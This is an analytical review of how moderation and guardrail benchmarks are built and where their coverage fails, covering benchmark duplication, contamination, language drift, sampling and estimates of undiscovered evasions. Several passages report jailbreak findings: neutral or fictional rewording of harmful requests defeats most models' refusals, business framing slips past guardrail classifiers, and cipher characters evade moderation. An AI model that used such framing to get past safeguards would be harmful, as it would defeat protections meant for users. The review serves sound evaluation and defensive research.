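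These results don't show that training data gathered by keyword caused the problem. The researchers could see AutoMod's decisions but not its training data or how it worked. Some messages, most of them containing particular slurs, neither appeared in the chat nor produced a notice. The researchers suspected that a separate Twitch filter had removed them before they reached AutoMod, so a list of banned words could explain part of the pattern.

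### Test prompts that state their purpose

Builders of benchmarks for AI models often write the harmful items themselves because suitable real ones are hard to get. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty at Quickium Technology, a company building a small detector for jailbreaks and *prompt injections* (malicious instructions inserted into a prompt). Labelled real attacks were scarce, harmful and harmless examples were badly unbalanced, and licences often ruled out commercial use. When the team removed data with restrictive licences from its training pool, the detector's F1 fell by about 0.16, and training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. The team attributed the drop to losing the variety of attacks in the removed data.

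Someone who writes a harmful prompt for a benchmark also needs other people to agree that it is harmful. HarmBench aimed to rule out innocent readings, and the simplest way to do that is to state the harmful purpose in the prompt. This suits HarmBench's design, in which a separate attack method disguises the request, but it is a problem when testers use the plain requests alone to test safety.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and in HarmBench's 200 standard requests include many openly harmful terms, along with phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught". They call these *triggering cues* and argue that real attackers rarely write this way, because such wording makes a refusal more likely. The argument is plausible for people who expect a filter, but it is based on the wording of the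 benchmarks, which was not compared with a sample of real attacks.

To test how much the open wording mattered, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 restate each request in neutral terms, and where necessary in an invented setting, while keeping its harmful aim and details. They sent the original and rewritten requests to ten AI models, without a separate moderator. On AdvBench, the original requests succeeded 3.86% of the time on average, and the rewritten ones 87.54%. For HarmBench, the average attack success rate was 10.55% before rewriting and 79.10% afterwards. GPT-4o, which had given no harmful answers to the original AdvBench requests, gave them to 81% of the rewritten ones. The average rose similarly, from 3.54% to 88.06%, on StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the method.

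GPT-5.1 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, so the result depends partly on its judgement. For a rewritten request, it rated how harmful the answer was and, separately, how usable its details would be in the real world. The attack counted as successful only if both ratings reached at least the middle of a five-point scale. For an original request, only the harm rating counted, so the rewritten requests had to meet a stricter standard in this respect.

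Golchin and Wetter compared the judge with the majority view of three human experts on 100 answers. The judge agreed with the majority 90% of the time on harm and 94% on usability. Most of the answers fell into the same class, so a judge that gave nearly every answer the same label could also have agreed with the majority often. The experts agreed with one another less, 82% of the time on harm and 77% on usability.

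Still, errors by the judge probably don't explain most of the increase. The lower bound of the confidence interval for agreement on harm is 83%. Even if 17% of all verdicts were wrong, and every error counted a failed attack as a success, the AdvBench rate would still be about 70%. This calculation assumes that the experts were right, including about whether an answer set in an invented world would be of any real use. A judge from another developer would be a useful check, because GPT-5.1 may have judged too often that its own rewrites kept the original aim.

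It is less clear why the rewrites worked. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models had refused the original requests largely because of the cues. But the rewriting could change the setting as well as the wording, and fictional framing was already a familiar way to get round refusals. A version that changed only the wording would help to separate the two effects. The uncertainty matters less for judging the benchmarks, because either way models answered requests with the same harmful aims once they were rewritten in a form that the benchmarks lacked. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which supplies data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing datasets are poor.

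Young found a similar weakness in guardrail classifiers. Across ten classifiers, the miss rate was 87.3% for harmful requests framed as ordinary business. It was 7.8% to 24.4% for categories from JailbreakBench, a published benchmark of mostly openly harmful requests. Young tested only 28 business-framed prompts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### Near-duplicates

Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. At a similarity of 0.95, over 45% of the prompts had at least one near-identical partner, and over 11% still had one at 0.99. When the researchers treated prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 as duplicates and kept one from each group, 207 were left. HarmBench lost none of its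 200 requests at that threshold, so duplication is mainly a problem with AdvBench.

For comparison, they took the same number of items from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the maths problems were unique, compared with about 11% of the AdvBench prompts. This comparison probably makes AdvBench look somewhat more repetitive than it is. Its prompts are short commands that often begin the same way, while each maths problem describes a situation with its own people and objects. Two commands can get a high similarity score because they share a sentence pattern, even if the requested tasks are different.

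Duplicates make a test seem more precise than it is. Kaur's upper bound of 0.57% for a model that gave no harmful answers on AdvBench rises to about 1.4% if only 207 of the prompts count. Duplicates also give some kinds of harm too much weight. Suppose a corpus has 100 items, and 40 of them are versions of one request. If the moderator blocks all 40 and misses 12 of the other 60, its miss rate is 12% when every item counts, but about 20% when the 40 versions count as one.

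The same items can also turn up in several benchmarks. StrongREJECT took 25 of its 313 prompts directly from AdvBench, and Golchin and Wetter removed those prompts to keep their tests separate. More than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or the main benchmarks derived from them. When a model does well on several of these benchmarks, the results are less independent than they appear.

### Published items in training data

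Once a corpus is public, developers can train moderators on it, deliberately or by accident. An attack that was unusual when it was collected then becomes recognisable to any moderator trained on the corpus. This can raise the moderator's score without making it much better at detecting new attacks.

Young found a gap between public and new prompts that is consistent with this. Qwen3Guard-8B, a guardrail model from Alibaba, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The margin of error on the new prompts was 8.2 points, so the Granite model's true drop could be close to zero.

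However, the two groups of prompts differ in more than age. Young names JailbreakBench and two collections of jailbreak prompts as the sources of the public group. Together they have at most 900 prompts, so at least 400 of the group's 1,300 must have come from somewhere else. The only other public source in the study is a sample of 500 harmless conversations. The source counts also add up to 1,545, not the stated total of 1,445. The difference matches the 100 harmless prompts listed for JailbreakBench, which seem to be missing from the total.

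If the stated totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts are correct, the public group had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new group had 135 and 10. A moderator that passed every prompt would score 38% on the public group and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points even without contamination.

We can use Young's overall results to estimate how the models did on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of the 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, at most ten of them harmless, so it caught 39 to 49 of the new harmful prompts. The rest of the 767 must have been public prompts. The table gives these estimates alongside the reported accuracies.

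| | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful / harmless | 800 / 500 | 135 / 10 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, reported accuracy | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, harmful prompts caught (estimate) | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, reported accuracy | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, harmful prompts caught (estimate) | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is still very large after this correction. Granite-Guardian's gap is small because its performance was mediocre on both groups, catching about half of the harmful prompts in each. That figure may understate the model's ability to recognise harm. Young reports that it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, although it classified just 49.9% correctly. The scoring program presumably could not read the remaining responses as either verdict.

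The new prompts may simply have been harder. Most of them presented a harmful aim in a plausible professional context, while many of the public ones were openly harmful or used well-known jailbreaks. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that the author expected to succeed. A guardrail might also have been right to let some of the new prompts through. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access), which many people could ask innocently. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail's developers might label some prompts differently.

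Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination. A moderator that had never trained on the public prompts could still do worse on new ones if they were harder or less familiar in style. A better test would use new prompts that matched the public ones in style and difficulty. If the moderator still did much better on the public prompts, memorisation would be the more likely explanation.

Neves and the GuardNet team reported an even sharper contrast. The widely used detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 test items that a language model had written for the team, but 0.000 on 200 items from JailbreakBench. They acknowledge that the first set partly overlapped with public material, because the language model could reproduce known attacks. They took the difference as evidence that protectai-v2 had memorised public examples and could not generalise.

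There is a problem with the second score. According to the paper, it is the best F1 that the detector reached at any threshold. But half of the JailbreakBench items are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag all of them would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

The best F1 over all thresholds therefore can't be below 0.667. The zero probably comes from a fixed threshold at which the detector flagged almost nothing. GuardNet's own best score on these items, 0.714, was only a little higher than the 0.667 it would get by flagging everything.

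The test may also not have suited the detector. The JailbreakBench items are plain requests with no jailbreak attached, and a detector built to recognise attack techniques could reasonably let them through. The result is weak evidence of contamination, because the first set had only 50 items and the team was testing a rival to its own product. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the test items with the detector's training data, as the OpenAI team did when it used the Jigsaw comments, but outsiders often don't have that data.

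### Language that changes after collection

A corpus goes out of date even if nobody trains on it, because people invent new words and give old ones new meanings. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. An older corpus might contain the word only in its food sense, or not at all. Some terms also become more offensive over time, while others become less so as the groups they once insulted start to use them.

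Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models and moderation tools on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell between 2017 and 2022, while F1 on harmless posts rose. GPT-4o, the best overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on older associations between words and miss newer ones.

A fall in the share of hateful posts in the sample may explain much of this decline more simply, because F1 depends on that share. One model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, which suggests that it labelled every post harmless. A model that does this has an F1 on harmless posts of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of harmless posts. Its scores on harmless posts, 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to about 29%.

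This change alone would lower the F1 on hateful posts. GPT-4o's two scores for 2017 imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless ones. If both rates had stayed the same, its F1 on hateful posts would have fallen to about 0.63 by 2022, compared with the actual 0.60. Most of the decline could therefore have happened without any change in language. The rest might reflect new words, new topics or changing views of what is offensive. Di Bonaventura and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

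Their other experiment avoids this problem by keeping the meaning fixed. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that the second replaced one word with a recently coined word or an old word used in a new sense. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4%, and Google's Perspective API on 2.9%. Since the meaning was the same, one of the two verdicts must have been wrong each time. Almost any edit to a sentence can change a borderline verdict, so also testing a familiar synonym would help show how many of the changes happened because the word was new.

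The researchers also compared the models' rankings in the two experiments with their rankings on four fixed hate speech benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19 and most were slightly negative, which suggests that the best models on fixed benchmarks were not the best at coping with change. But with only 20 models, all eight of the 90% confidence intervals included zero, and the data are compatible with either a negative relationship or a modest positive one. They provide little evidence that fixed benchmarks rank models well, but they can't show that the rankings are wrong.

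People trying to evade a moderator have a reason to change their language faster than everyone else, so an older corpus may contain only coded terms they have since replaced. Builders can add recent examples each year, but a score on the updated corpus isn't directly comparable with last year's. They would need to keep the old items as a separate set to tell whether a lower score was due to a worse moderator or a harder test.

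## How gaps in coverage are found

Adding recent examples to a corpus fills only the gaps that somebody has noticed. To find the others, a tester has to compare the corpus with something else, such as the moderator's written policy or content that people get past the moderator.

### Comparing the corpus with the policy

The most direct check needs only the corpus and the policy. The tester makes a grid with a row for each clause of the policy and a column for each attack family in each language, or in each medium if the policy also covers images and audio. They then count the harmful items that belong in each cell. The table below shows these counts for an invented corpus of 600 harmful items.

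| | English, plain | English, altered spelling | English, coded terms | Spanish, plain | Spanish, altered spelling | Spanish, coded terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 140 | 40 | 6 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Drug adverts | 80 | 30 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 130 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the 18 combinations of clause, wording and language have no items, even though every clause has at least 180 items, each form of wording has at least 56, and 119 items are in Spanish. Of the 56 items with coded terms, 50 are drug adverts and only six are threats, all in English. A moderator could miss all six threats and lose only one percentage point of recall. Even if it blocked all six, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for coded threats in English would be 39%.

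Some empty cells don't matter, because few people would have a use for that combination. Filling all the rest soon becomes impractical. With 41 clauses, ten attack families and five languages, the grid has 2,050 cells. A tester needs about 60 items with no misses to put the upper bound on a cell's miss rate at 5%, so the full grid would take about 123,000 items.

In *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) filled one axis of such a grid with the 41 clauses of Facebook's November 2022 hate speech policy. Annotators tried to find at least 200 hateful examples for each clause in existing datasets, but found only three for the clause on products or services that aim to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The team wrote more examples by hand or generated them with GPT-3 until every clause had at least 50 that the annotators accepted.

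Zheng and colleagues then tested four moderators. Facebook sorts its clauses into four tiers, with the most severe first. On average, the moderators missed 34% of the hateful examples in each of the first two tiers, 59% in the third and 52% in the fourth. Most of the moderators did badly on the clause that had yielded only three examples. Some of these misses may reflect different definitions of hate speech, since not all the moderators were built to apply Facebook's rules. Training data was also part of the problem. When the team added half of its collection to the training data of an open-source detector, the detector's miss rate on hateful test examples from the other half fell from 45.4% to 22.2%.

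A row with many examples can still cover a narrow range of content. The annotators searched for words they associated with each clause, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may favour those words and contain little implicit hate. About two thirds of the examples came from a single dataset, DynaHate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of AI agents. Nine benchmarks focused mainly on safety when several agents interact, but all nine ran in closed test environments and gave the agents only limited tools.

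Testers can also check coverage against a list of risks from outside the company. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) compared HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 45 risk categories from regulations and company policies, and found significant gaps. Such comparisons are harder when a benchmark's makers don't state what it covers. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 66% of 210 safety benchmarks did not explicitly specify the risks they covered.

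A simple grid also assumes that each item breaks one rule. For *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,400 texts. Of these, 980 broke at least one rule, and 81% of those 980 broke two or more. They scored models with micro-F1, which pools all decisions and so mostly reflects common violations, and macro-F1, which averages the category scores and so counts rare violations as much as common ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79 and a macro-F1 of 0.54. It was good at finding insults, which appeared in 575 texts, and much worse at rare categories such as drug abuse, which appeared in 34.

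Dong and colleagues created many of these combinations by having a language model merge simpler texts. The results therefore show how well models handle mixed violations, but not which mixtures are common on a real platform.

Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the policy by judging another 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the rules for shopping reviews and 0.51 under those for esports chat, which allow most insults. They suggest that models react to how offensive the words sound and neglect the rules. That may be right, but the shopping rules also forbid the two most common violations in the set, while the esports rules forbid neither. Precision would probably fall anyway with fewer real violations to find. Some cells also contained very few texts. Only one text contained hate based on socioeconomic class, so a model's recall there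 could only be 0% or 100%.

Tests of disguises must also use questions that the guardrail blocks in plain form. If it passes the plain version of a question, passing the disguised version is no evidence that the disguise worked. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Against Moderation Guardrails via Cipher Characters*, counted how many plain questions from three published sets triggered OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the counts at medium and high severity.

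| | Hate | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 3 |
| HarmBench | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 | 6 / 5 | 2 / 6 |
| JailbreakBench | 3 / 1 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 5 |

Only 60 questions triggered the service, and nine of the 24 cells are empty. One likely reason is that many questions in these sets ask for help with crimes, which the four categories leave out. Jin and colleagues wrote 160 new questions for their own benchmark, JAMBench, with 20 in each combination of category and severity. All of them triggered the service. The severity labels are hard to interpret because the team's scheme puts OpenAI's category for threatening hate under medium and its general hate category under high. Because JAMBench contains only questions that the guardrail flags in plain form, it gives testers a proper baseline for disguises, but it can't reveal harm that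 the guardrail misses undisguised.

### Clustering the items

A grid counts 50 versions of one request as 50 items. Clustering can show how varied the items are, and it doesn't need the policy. The tester converts the texts to numbers with an embedding model, as Golchin and Wetter did to find the near-duplicates in AdvBench. An algorithm then groups texts with similar numbers, and the tester looks at the size and contents of each group.

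One way to summarise the result is the effective number of clusters,

K = 1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of items in cluster i. The sum is the chance that two items picked at random come from the same cluster. If 1,000 items are spread evenly over 50 clusters, K is 50. If half of them are in one cluster and the rest are spread evenly over the other 49, K is only about 4, even though there are still 50 clusters. The small clusters are the thin regions where the tester should consider collecting more.

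Clustering a single corpus can't reveal a region where it has no items. To find one, the tester needs to pool the corpus with other benchmarks or recent traffic and look for clusters to which the corpus contributes little or nothing. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) pooled five safety benchmarks and found six clusters, which a language model labelled by type of harm. A benchmark from the company Gretel concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. A developer who used only one of these two would have few examples of some harms that the other covered well.

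The number of clusters depends partly on the method. Bennion and colleagues used two criteria to choose it, and one gave five clusters while the other gave six. They also reduced each embedding to two dimensions, which loses information, and chose the settings that separated the clusters best. Their *silhouette score* was 0.47, which indicates moderate separation. The score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the next one.

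A bigger concern for studying evasion is that Bennion and colleagues first removed prompts of unusual length. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a long story or set of instructions, so this step may have removed some of the most relevant items. They note that jailbreak attempts often show up as outliers.

Embeddings also tend to group texts by topic. Plain and disguised drug-related items may all end up in one cluster, which can look well covered even when it contains hardly any disguised items. To find such gaps, the tester could cluster the items within each topic, or sort them by spelling, format and language before looking at their meaning.

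Similarity scores are easy to overinterpret. Dong and colleagues compared the average embeddings of the categories in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and described some pairs as almost indistinguishable. The most similar pair, breaking into computer systems and writing malware, scored 0.289, where 1 is a perfect match. The two topics clearly overlap, but a score that low doesn't show that they are the same.

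### Looking at what got through

Grids and clusters cover only material that somebody has already written or collected. Content that the moderator passed can contain evasions nobody had thought of, so many operators collect user reports, appeals and reviews of serious incidents. Appeals come mostly from people whose content the moderator blocked, so they reveal more about overblocking than about misses. Incident reviews can show in detail how one item got through, but they cover only harm that somebody noticed.

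User reports are incomplete too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation on the image-sharing platform Pinterest between confirmed user reports and *prevalence*, the share of views that go to violating content.

Figures about removed content don't show how much a platform missed. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Facebook reported that its systems had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user flagged it, up from 23.6%. Facebook acknowledged this limitation. If a platform removed 1,000 hateful posts, found 970 of them itself and left another 9,000 up, the rate would still be 97%. The metric in Meta's *Precision* (2025) also covers only content the company acted on.

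Prevalence is more useful here because it includes violations that moderation missed. Meta estimates it by sampling content views and having people label what was on the screen. For some violations, it samples more heavily where they are more common. Two people may review an item, and a third settles any disagreement. If violations are too rare for a precise estimate, Meta gives only an upper limit. The measurement covers parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but excludes private messages.

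Random sampling is a slow way to find rare evasions. Suppose one view in 20,000 shows a successful evasion. A sample of 10,000 views has a 39% chance of including at least one, and it would take about 60,000 views to raise the chance to 95%. Collecting 100 examples would take around two million views.

Pinterest samples more efficiently by using its moderation models' risk scores. In the usual setup, the weight of item j is

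wⱼ = Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε),

where Cⱼ is its number of views, sⱼ is its risk score and ε is a small number that keeps the weight above zero. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its weight. To keep the prevalence estimate unbiased, the calculation gives each sampled item less influence the more likely it was to be drawn. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone.

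However, an evasion usually gets through because its risk score is low. If the average score is 0.2 and an evasion scores 0.02, the weighted method will select it about a tenth as often as sampling by views alone would. The prevalence estimate stays unbiased, because an evasion that is selected counts for ten times as much. But the tester sees fewer evasions, and the estimate becomes less stable. Dobi and colleagues' simulations don't cover this case, because even when they made the scores much less accurate, violations were still more common in the sample than in the population. A tester looking for evasions should therefore select part of the sample without using the scores.

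Sampling an evasion doesn't help if the labeller doesn't recognise it. Dobi and colleagues use a language model for most of the labelling, and give this formula for the effect of its errors:

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true prevalence, r is the labeller's recall and f is its false-positive rate. If θ is 0.1%, f is also 0.1% and r is 90%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. An operator who knows r and f can correct for this by solving for θ. Pinterest estimates them by having people check a random subset of the labels, but that works only if those people recognise the evasions that the model missed.

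Suppose that a million views include 1,000 violations, of which 200 are disguised. The labeller catches 720 of the 800 plain violations (90%) and 40 of the disguised ones (20%), with no false positives. If the people checking the labels miss the same disguised violations, they will estimate the labeller's recall at about 90%. Correcting for that recall gives a total of about 844 violations, which is moderately below the true 1,000. The error in the disguised share is larger, because disguised items will appear to make up about 5% of violations instead of 20%.

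A third reviewer helps when the first two make random mistakes, but not when none of them knows what a coded term means. Reviewers from the community that uses the term are more likely to understand it, especially if they can see the replies. An operator can also keep old samples and relabel them once a disguise becomes known, to see how many cases the original labellers missed.

At Pinterest, experts examine violations that attract many views and recur in the sample from day to day. They classify each as an unclear point in the policy, a new kind of threat or a labelling mistake. The new threats can then become new columns in the grid.

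### Estimating what nobody has found

Suppose a team has logged 200 successful evasions and sorted them into kinds, and that 18 of the kinds occur only once. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next evasion will be of a new kind is

18 / 200 = 9%.

To see why, suppose we remove one evasion from the log at random. There is a 9% chance that it is one of the 18, in which case no others of its kind remain. If the next evasion comes from the same source, the chance that it is of a kind not already in the log should be about the same.

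The estimate can be quite imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds, provided that the draws are independent. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N),

where N is the number of draws. For 200 evasions and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 36 percentage points. Typical errors are smaller, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible distribution, but it would take about 10,000 evasions to bring the limit down to 5 points.

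Good–Turing also doesn't estimate how many kinds are missing. The 9% could come from five fairly common kinds or from thousands of very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts the log. If a stricter editor decided that 12 of the 18 were variants of kinds already in the log, only six would be left and the estimate would fall to 3%, though the evasions would be the same.

Software engineers use the same method in *fuzzing*, where a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs into software to find errors. *STADS* (2018) uses Good–Turing to put an upper limit on the chance that an error within the fuzzer's search space remains undiscovered. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) notes that in fuzzing a machine, not a user, generates the inputs. The same limitation applies when a tester generates attacks with a language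 model. A low Good–Turing estimate would mean that the model was unlikely to produce new kinds of attack, but people might still think of many.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) measures the remaining risk from unseen failures relative to what an imperfect labeller has found so far, and notes that a more accurate labeller can find these failures sooner. A kind of evasion that the labeller never recognises will not appear in the log.

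Adversaries also choose evasions that work rather than drawing them at random, and what works changes when the operator responds. If the operator updates the moderator to block every kind of evasion in the log, any evasion that succeeds afterwards must be of a new kind, so the chance that a successful evasion is new would be 100%, compared with the 9% estimated from the log.

*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of missing kinds. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging one catch, releasing it and seeing how many tagged animals turn up in the next. Here, suppose one team of testers finds 30 kinds of evasion and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The first team found half of the second team's kinds. If the second team's findings are a fair sample of all kinds, the first team has found about half of those too, which gives a total of

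30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together the teams found 42, which leaves 18 unfound. Even under ideal conditions, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 42 to 75 for the total, so the number still unfound could be from 0 to 33.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the main assumption, that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. Testers rarely meet it, because two teams that have read the same papers and used the same tools will try many of the same things. Suppose there are really 60 kinds, but shared habits raise the overlap from 12 to 18. The estimated total falls to 40. The teams have found 36 kinds between them, so only four seem to be missing when 24 are. Another 100 kinds that neither team would ever think of trying would not change the counts or the estimate.

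Using teams with deliberately different methods can make the estimated number of gaps too high. If one team concentrates on spelling and the other on fictional settings, their findings will overlap little, which raises the estimate. Overestimating is usually safer than underestimating, and the two teams will probably find more gaps between them than two similar teams would.

An operator can check part of the review process by adding evasions it already knows about to the review queue. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes security teams that do something similar, planting flaws in software and counting how many the testers find. If reviewers caught only half of the planted evasions, the operator would know that the log was missing many evasions of those kinds. The result might not apply to other kinds, and the operator can't plant kinds it doesn't know about.

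### Studying disagreements

Human labels are expensive, so they are best used where they are most likely to reveal a mistake. A tester can run several moderators over the same unlabelled content and send people the items on which the decisions differ. If the moderators are all supposed to apply the same policy, at least one must be wrong on each of these items. When separate moderators check an AI model's inputs and outputs, the tester can also look for requests that the input moderator passed but whose answers the output moderator blocked, since some of these requests will be disguised.

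Many disagreements between moderators come from their thresholds. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, raising the threshold of Google's Perspective API from 0.5 to 0.7 increased its miss rate on the most severe tier from 35% to 62%, while its false-positive rate fell from 65% to 43%. Comparing those two settings would produce many disagreements, even though the model was the same. The remaining differences are more informative if the moderators are first set to block a similar share of harmless content.

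People also disagree. The annotators for HateModerate agreed 89.64% of the time on whether a hateful example matched its clause, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.521. When careful readers disagree about an item, the policy may be unclear and the moderator may not have made a mistake. Asking each reader what the text means before asking whether it breaks a rule helps identify the source of the disagreement. Readers may have found a disguise if they understand the text differently, but otherwise they are probably disagreeing about the policy.

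Dong and colleagues used disagreement between models to label GMP. Three models from different developers judged each text. The team classed a text as simple if all three agreed, medium if two agreed, and difficult if all three gave different answers, and sent the difficult texts to a human expert. This saves a lot of human work, but the experts don't see a text when all three models make the same mistake. For example, if none of the models detected a disguise, they would all label the text harmless and no expert would review it.

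Moderators can share many of their mistakes. Suppose two moderators each miss 200 of 1,000 harmful items, and 120 of those are the same. They will disagree on 160 harmful items, which the tester can find and study. Each moderator catches 800 items, 720 of them in common, so capture–recapture estimates a total of 889 harmful items. The moderators have caught 880 between them, which would leave only nine uncaught, but both have missed 120. To find any of those, the tester has to sample items that both moderators passed. Nearly all of these will be harmless, so the search is as slow as any other random search for rare evasions.

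### Why nobody can certify that the list is complete

An evasion can go undetected if nobody at the company has thought of it and neither the company's reviewers nor any available moderator can understand it. The grid has no column for it. If it turns up in a random sample, the labellers mark it as harmless, and if several moderators see it, they all pass it. The results can therefore look complete however large the gap in coverage is.

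Even a long run without discoveries is weak evidence that no new patterns remain. In the survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the search for new patterns stopped when further batches of 10 to 15 benchmarks added none. If a batch of 15 is a random sample and contains nothing new, the chance that the next benchmark shows a new pattern could still be as high as 18% (the 95% upper bound).

The list of harms may be incomplete too. Zheng and colleagues accept that Facebook's 41 clauses may not cover all hate speech. Similarly, Spring (2023) says in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that whether something counts as a software vulnerability depends on a security policy, which may be partly unwritten and may change. A kind of harm can be missing from a corpus because nobody has yet decided that it is harmful.

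Spring goes further and argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. He relies on a theorem that no general procedure can decide every non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem is about programs, so it doesn't prove that there are endless ways to evade a moderator. But his advice to rely less on finding every flaw and more on fixing flaws quickly and limiting the damage applies equally well to moderation.

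Continued searching can still be worthwhile. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers an organisation that learns about attacks from automated tests, human testers and real incidents, each with its own blind spots. If the chance of finding and fixing a particular gap in round t is at least qₜ, and the sum of the qₜ grows without limit, the gap will eventually be closed with probability 1. For example, if the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there is only a 1% chance that the gap is still open after 99 rounds. If they fall faster, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the gap will never be closed. If no defender can recognise a gap, the chance of closing it is zero in every round, and new gaps can appear during the search.

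## Fixed tests that vary the form of the harm

A tester who suspects that a moderator misses a certain disguise can take harmful content that the moderator blocks in plain form, change only how it is expressed, and run the moderator again. If the new version passes and is still just as harmful, the change of form must be the reason.

A static test can systematically include several forms of the same harm. This separates the form of the harm from its topic, which a sample of collected content rarely does. The test still covers only the forms its builders thought of.

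### HateCheck

Software engineers often test a program one function at a time, using inputs for which they know the correct output. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this method to hate speech. They drew 59 ideas for tests from a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29 of them.

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, and each covers one way of expressing hate, such as a threat, a slur, a question or an altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles hate. In one, the writer quotes a hateful statement to condemn it.

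The team wrote each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible. A moderator that ignored the changed words would give both versions the same verdict, so it would get exactly one right.

Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial moderators, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two detectors they trained from BERT, an older language model. They trained one detector on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on four of the tests and overall.

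| | Cases | BERT, smaller set | BERT, larger set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: openly expressed hatred of a group | 140 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hateful: characters replaced with similar ones | 173 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Harmless: a hateful statement negated | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: hate quoted in order to condemn it | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
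| All hateful cases | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective caught nearly all the openly expressed hate but less than 70% of the hate with replaced characters. It also blocked almost every sentence that negated a hateful statement, for example by saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. SiftNinja did well on harmless text mainly because it blocked little text of any kind. An overall accuracy figure would not show either system's pattern of errors.

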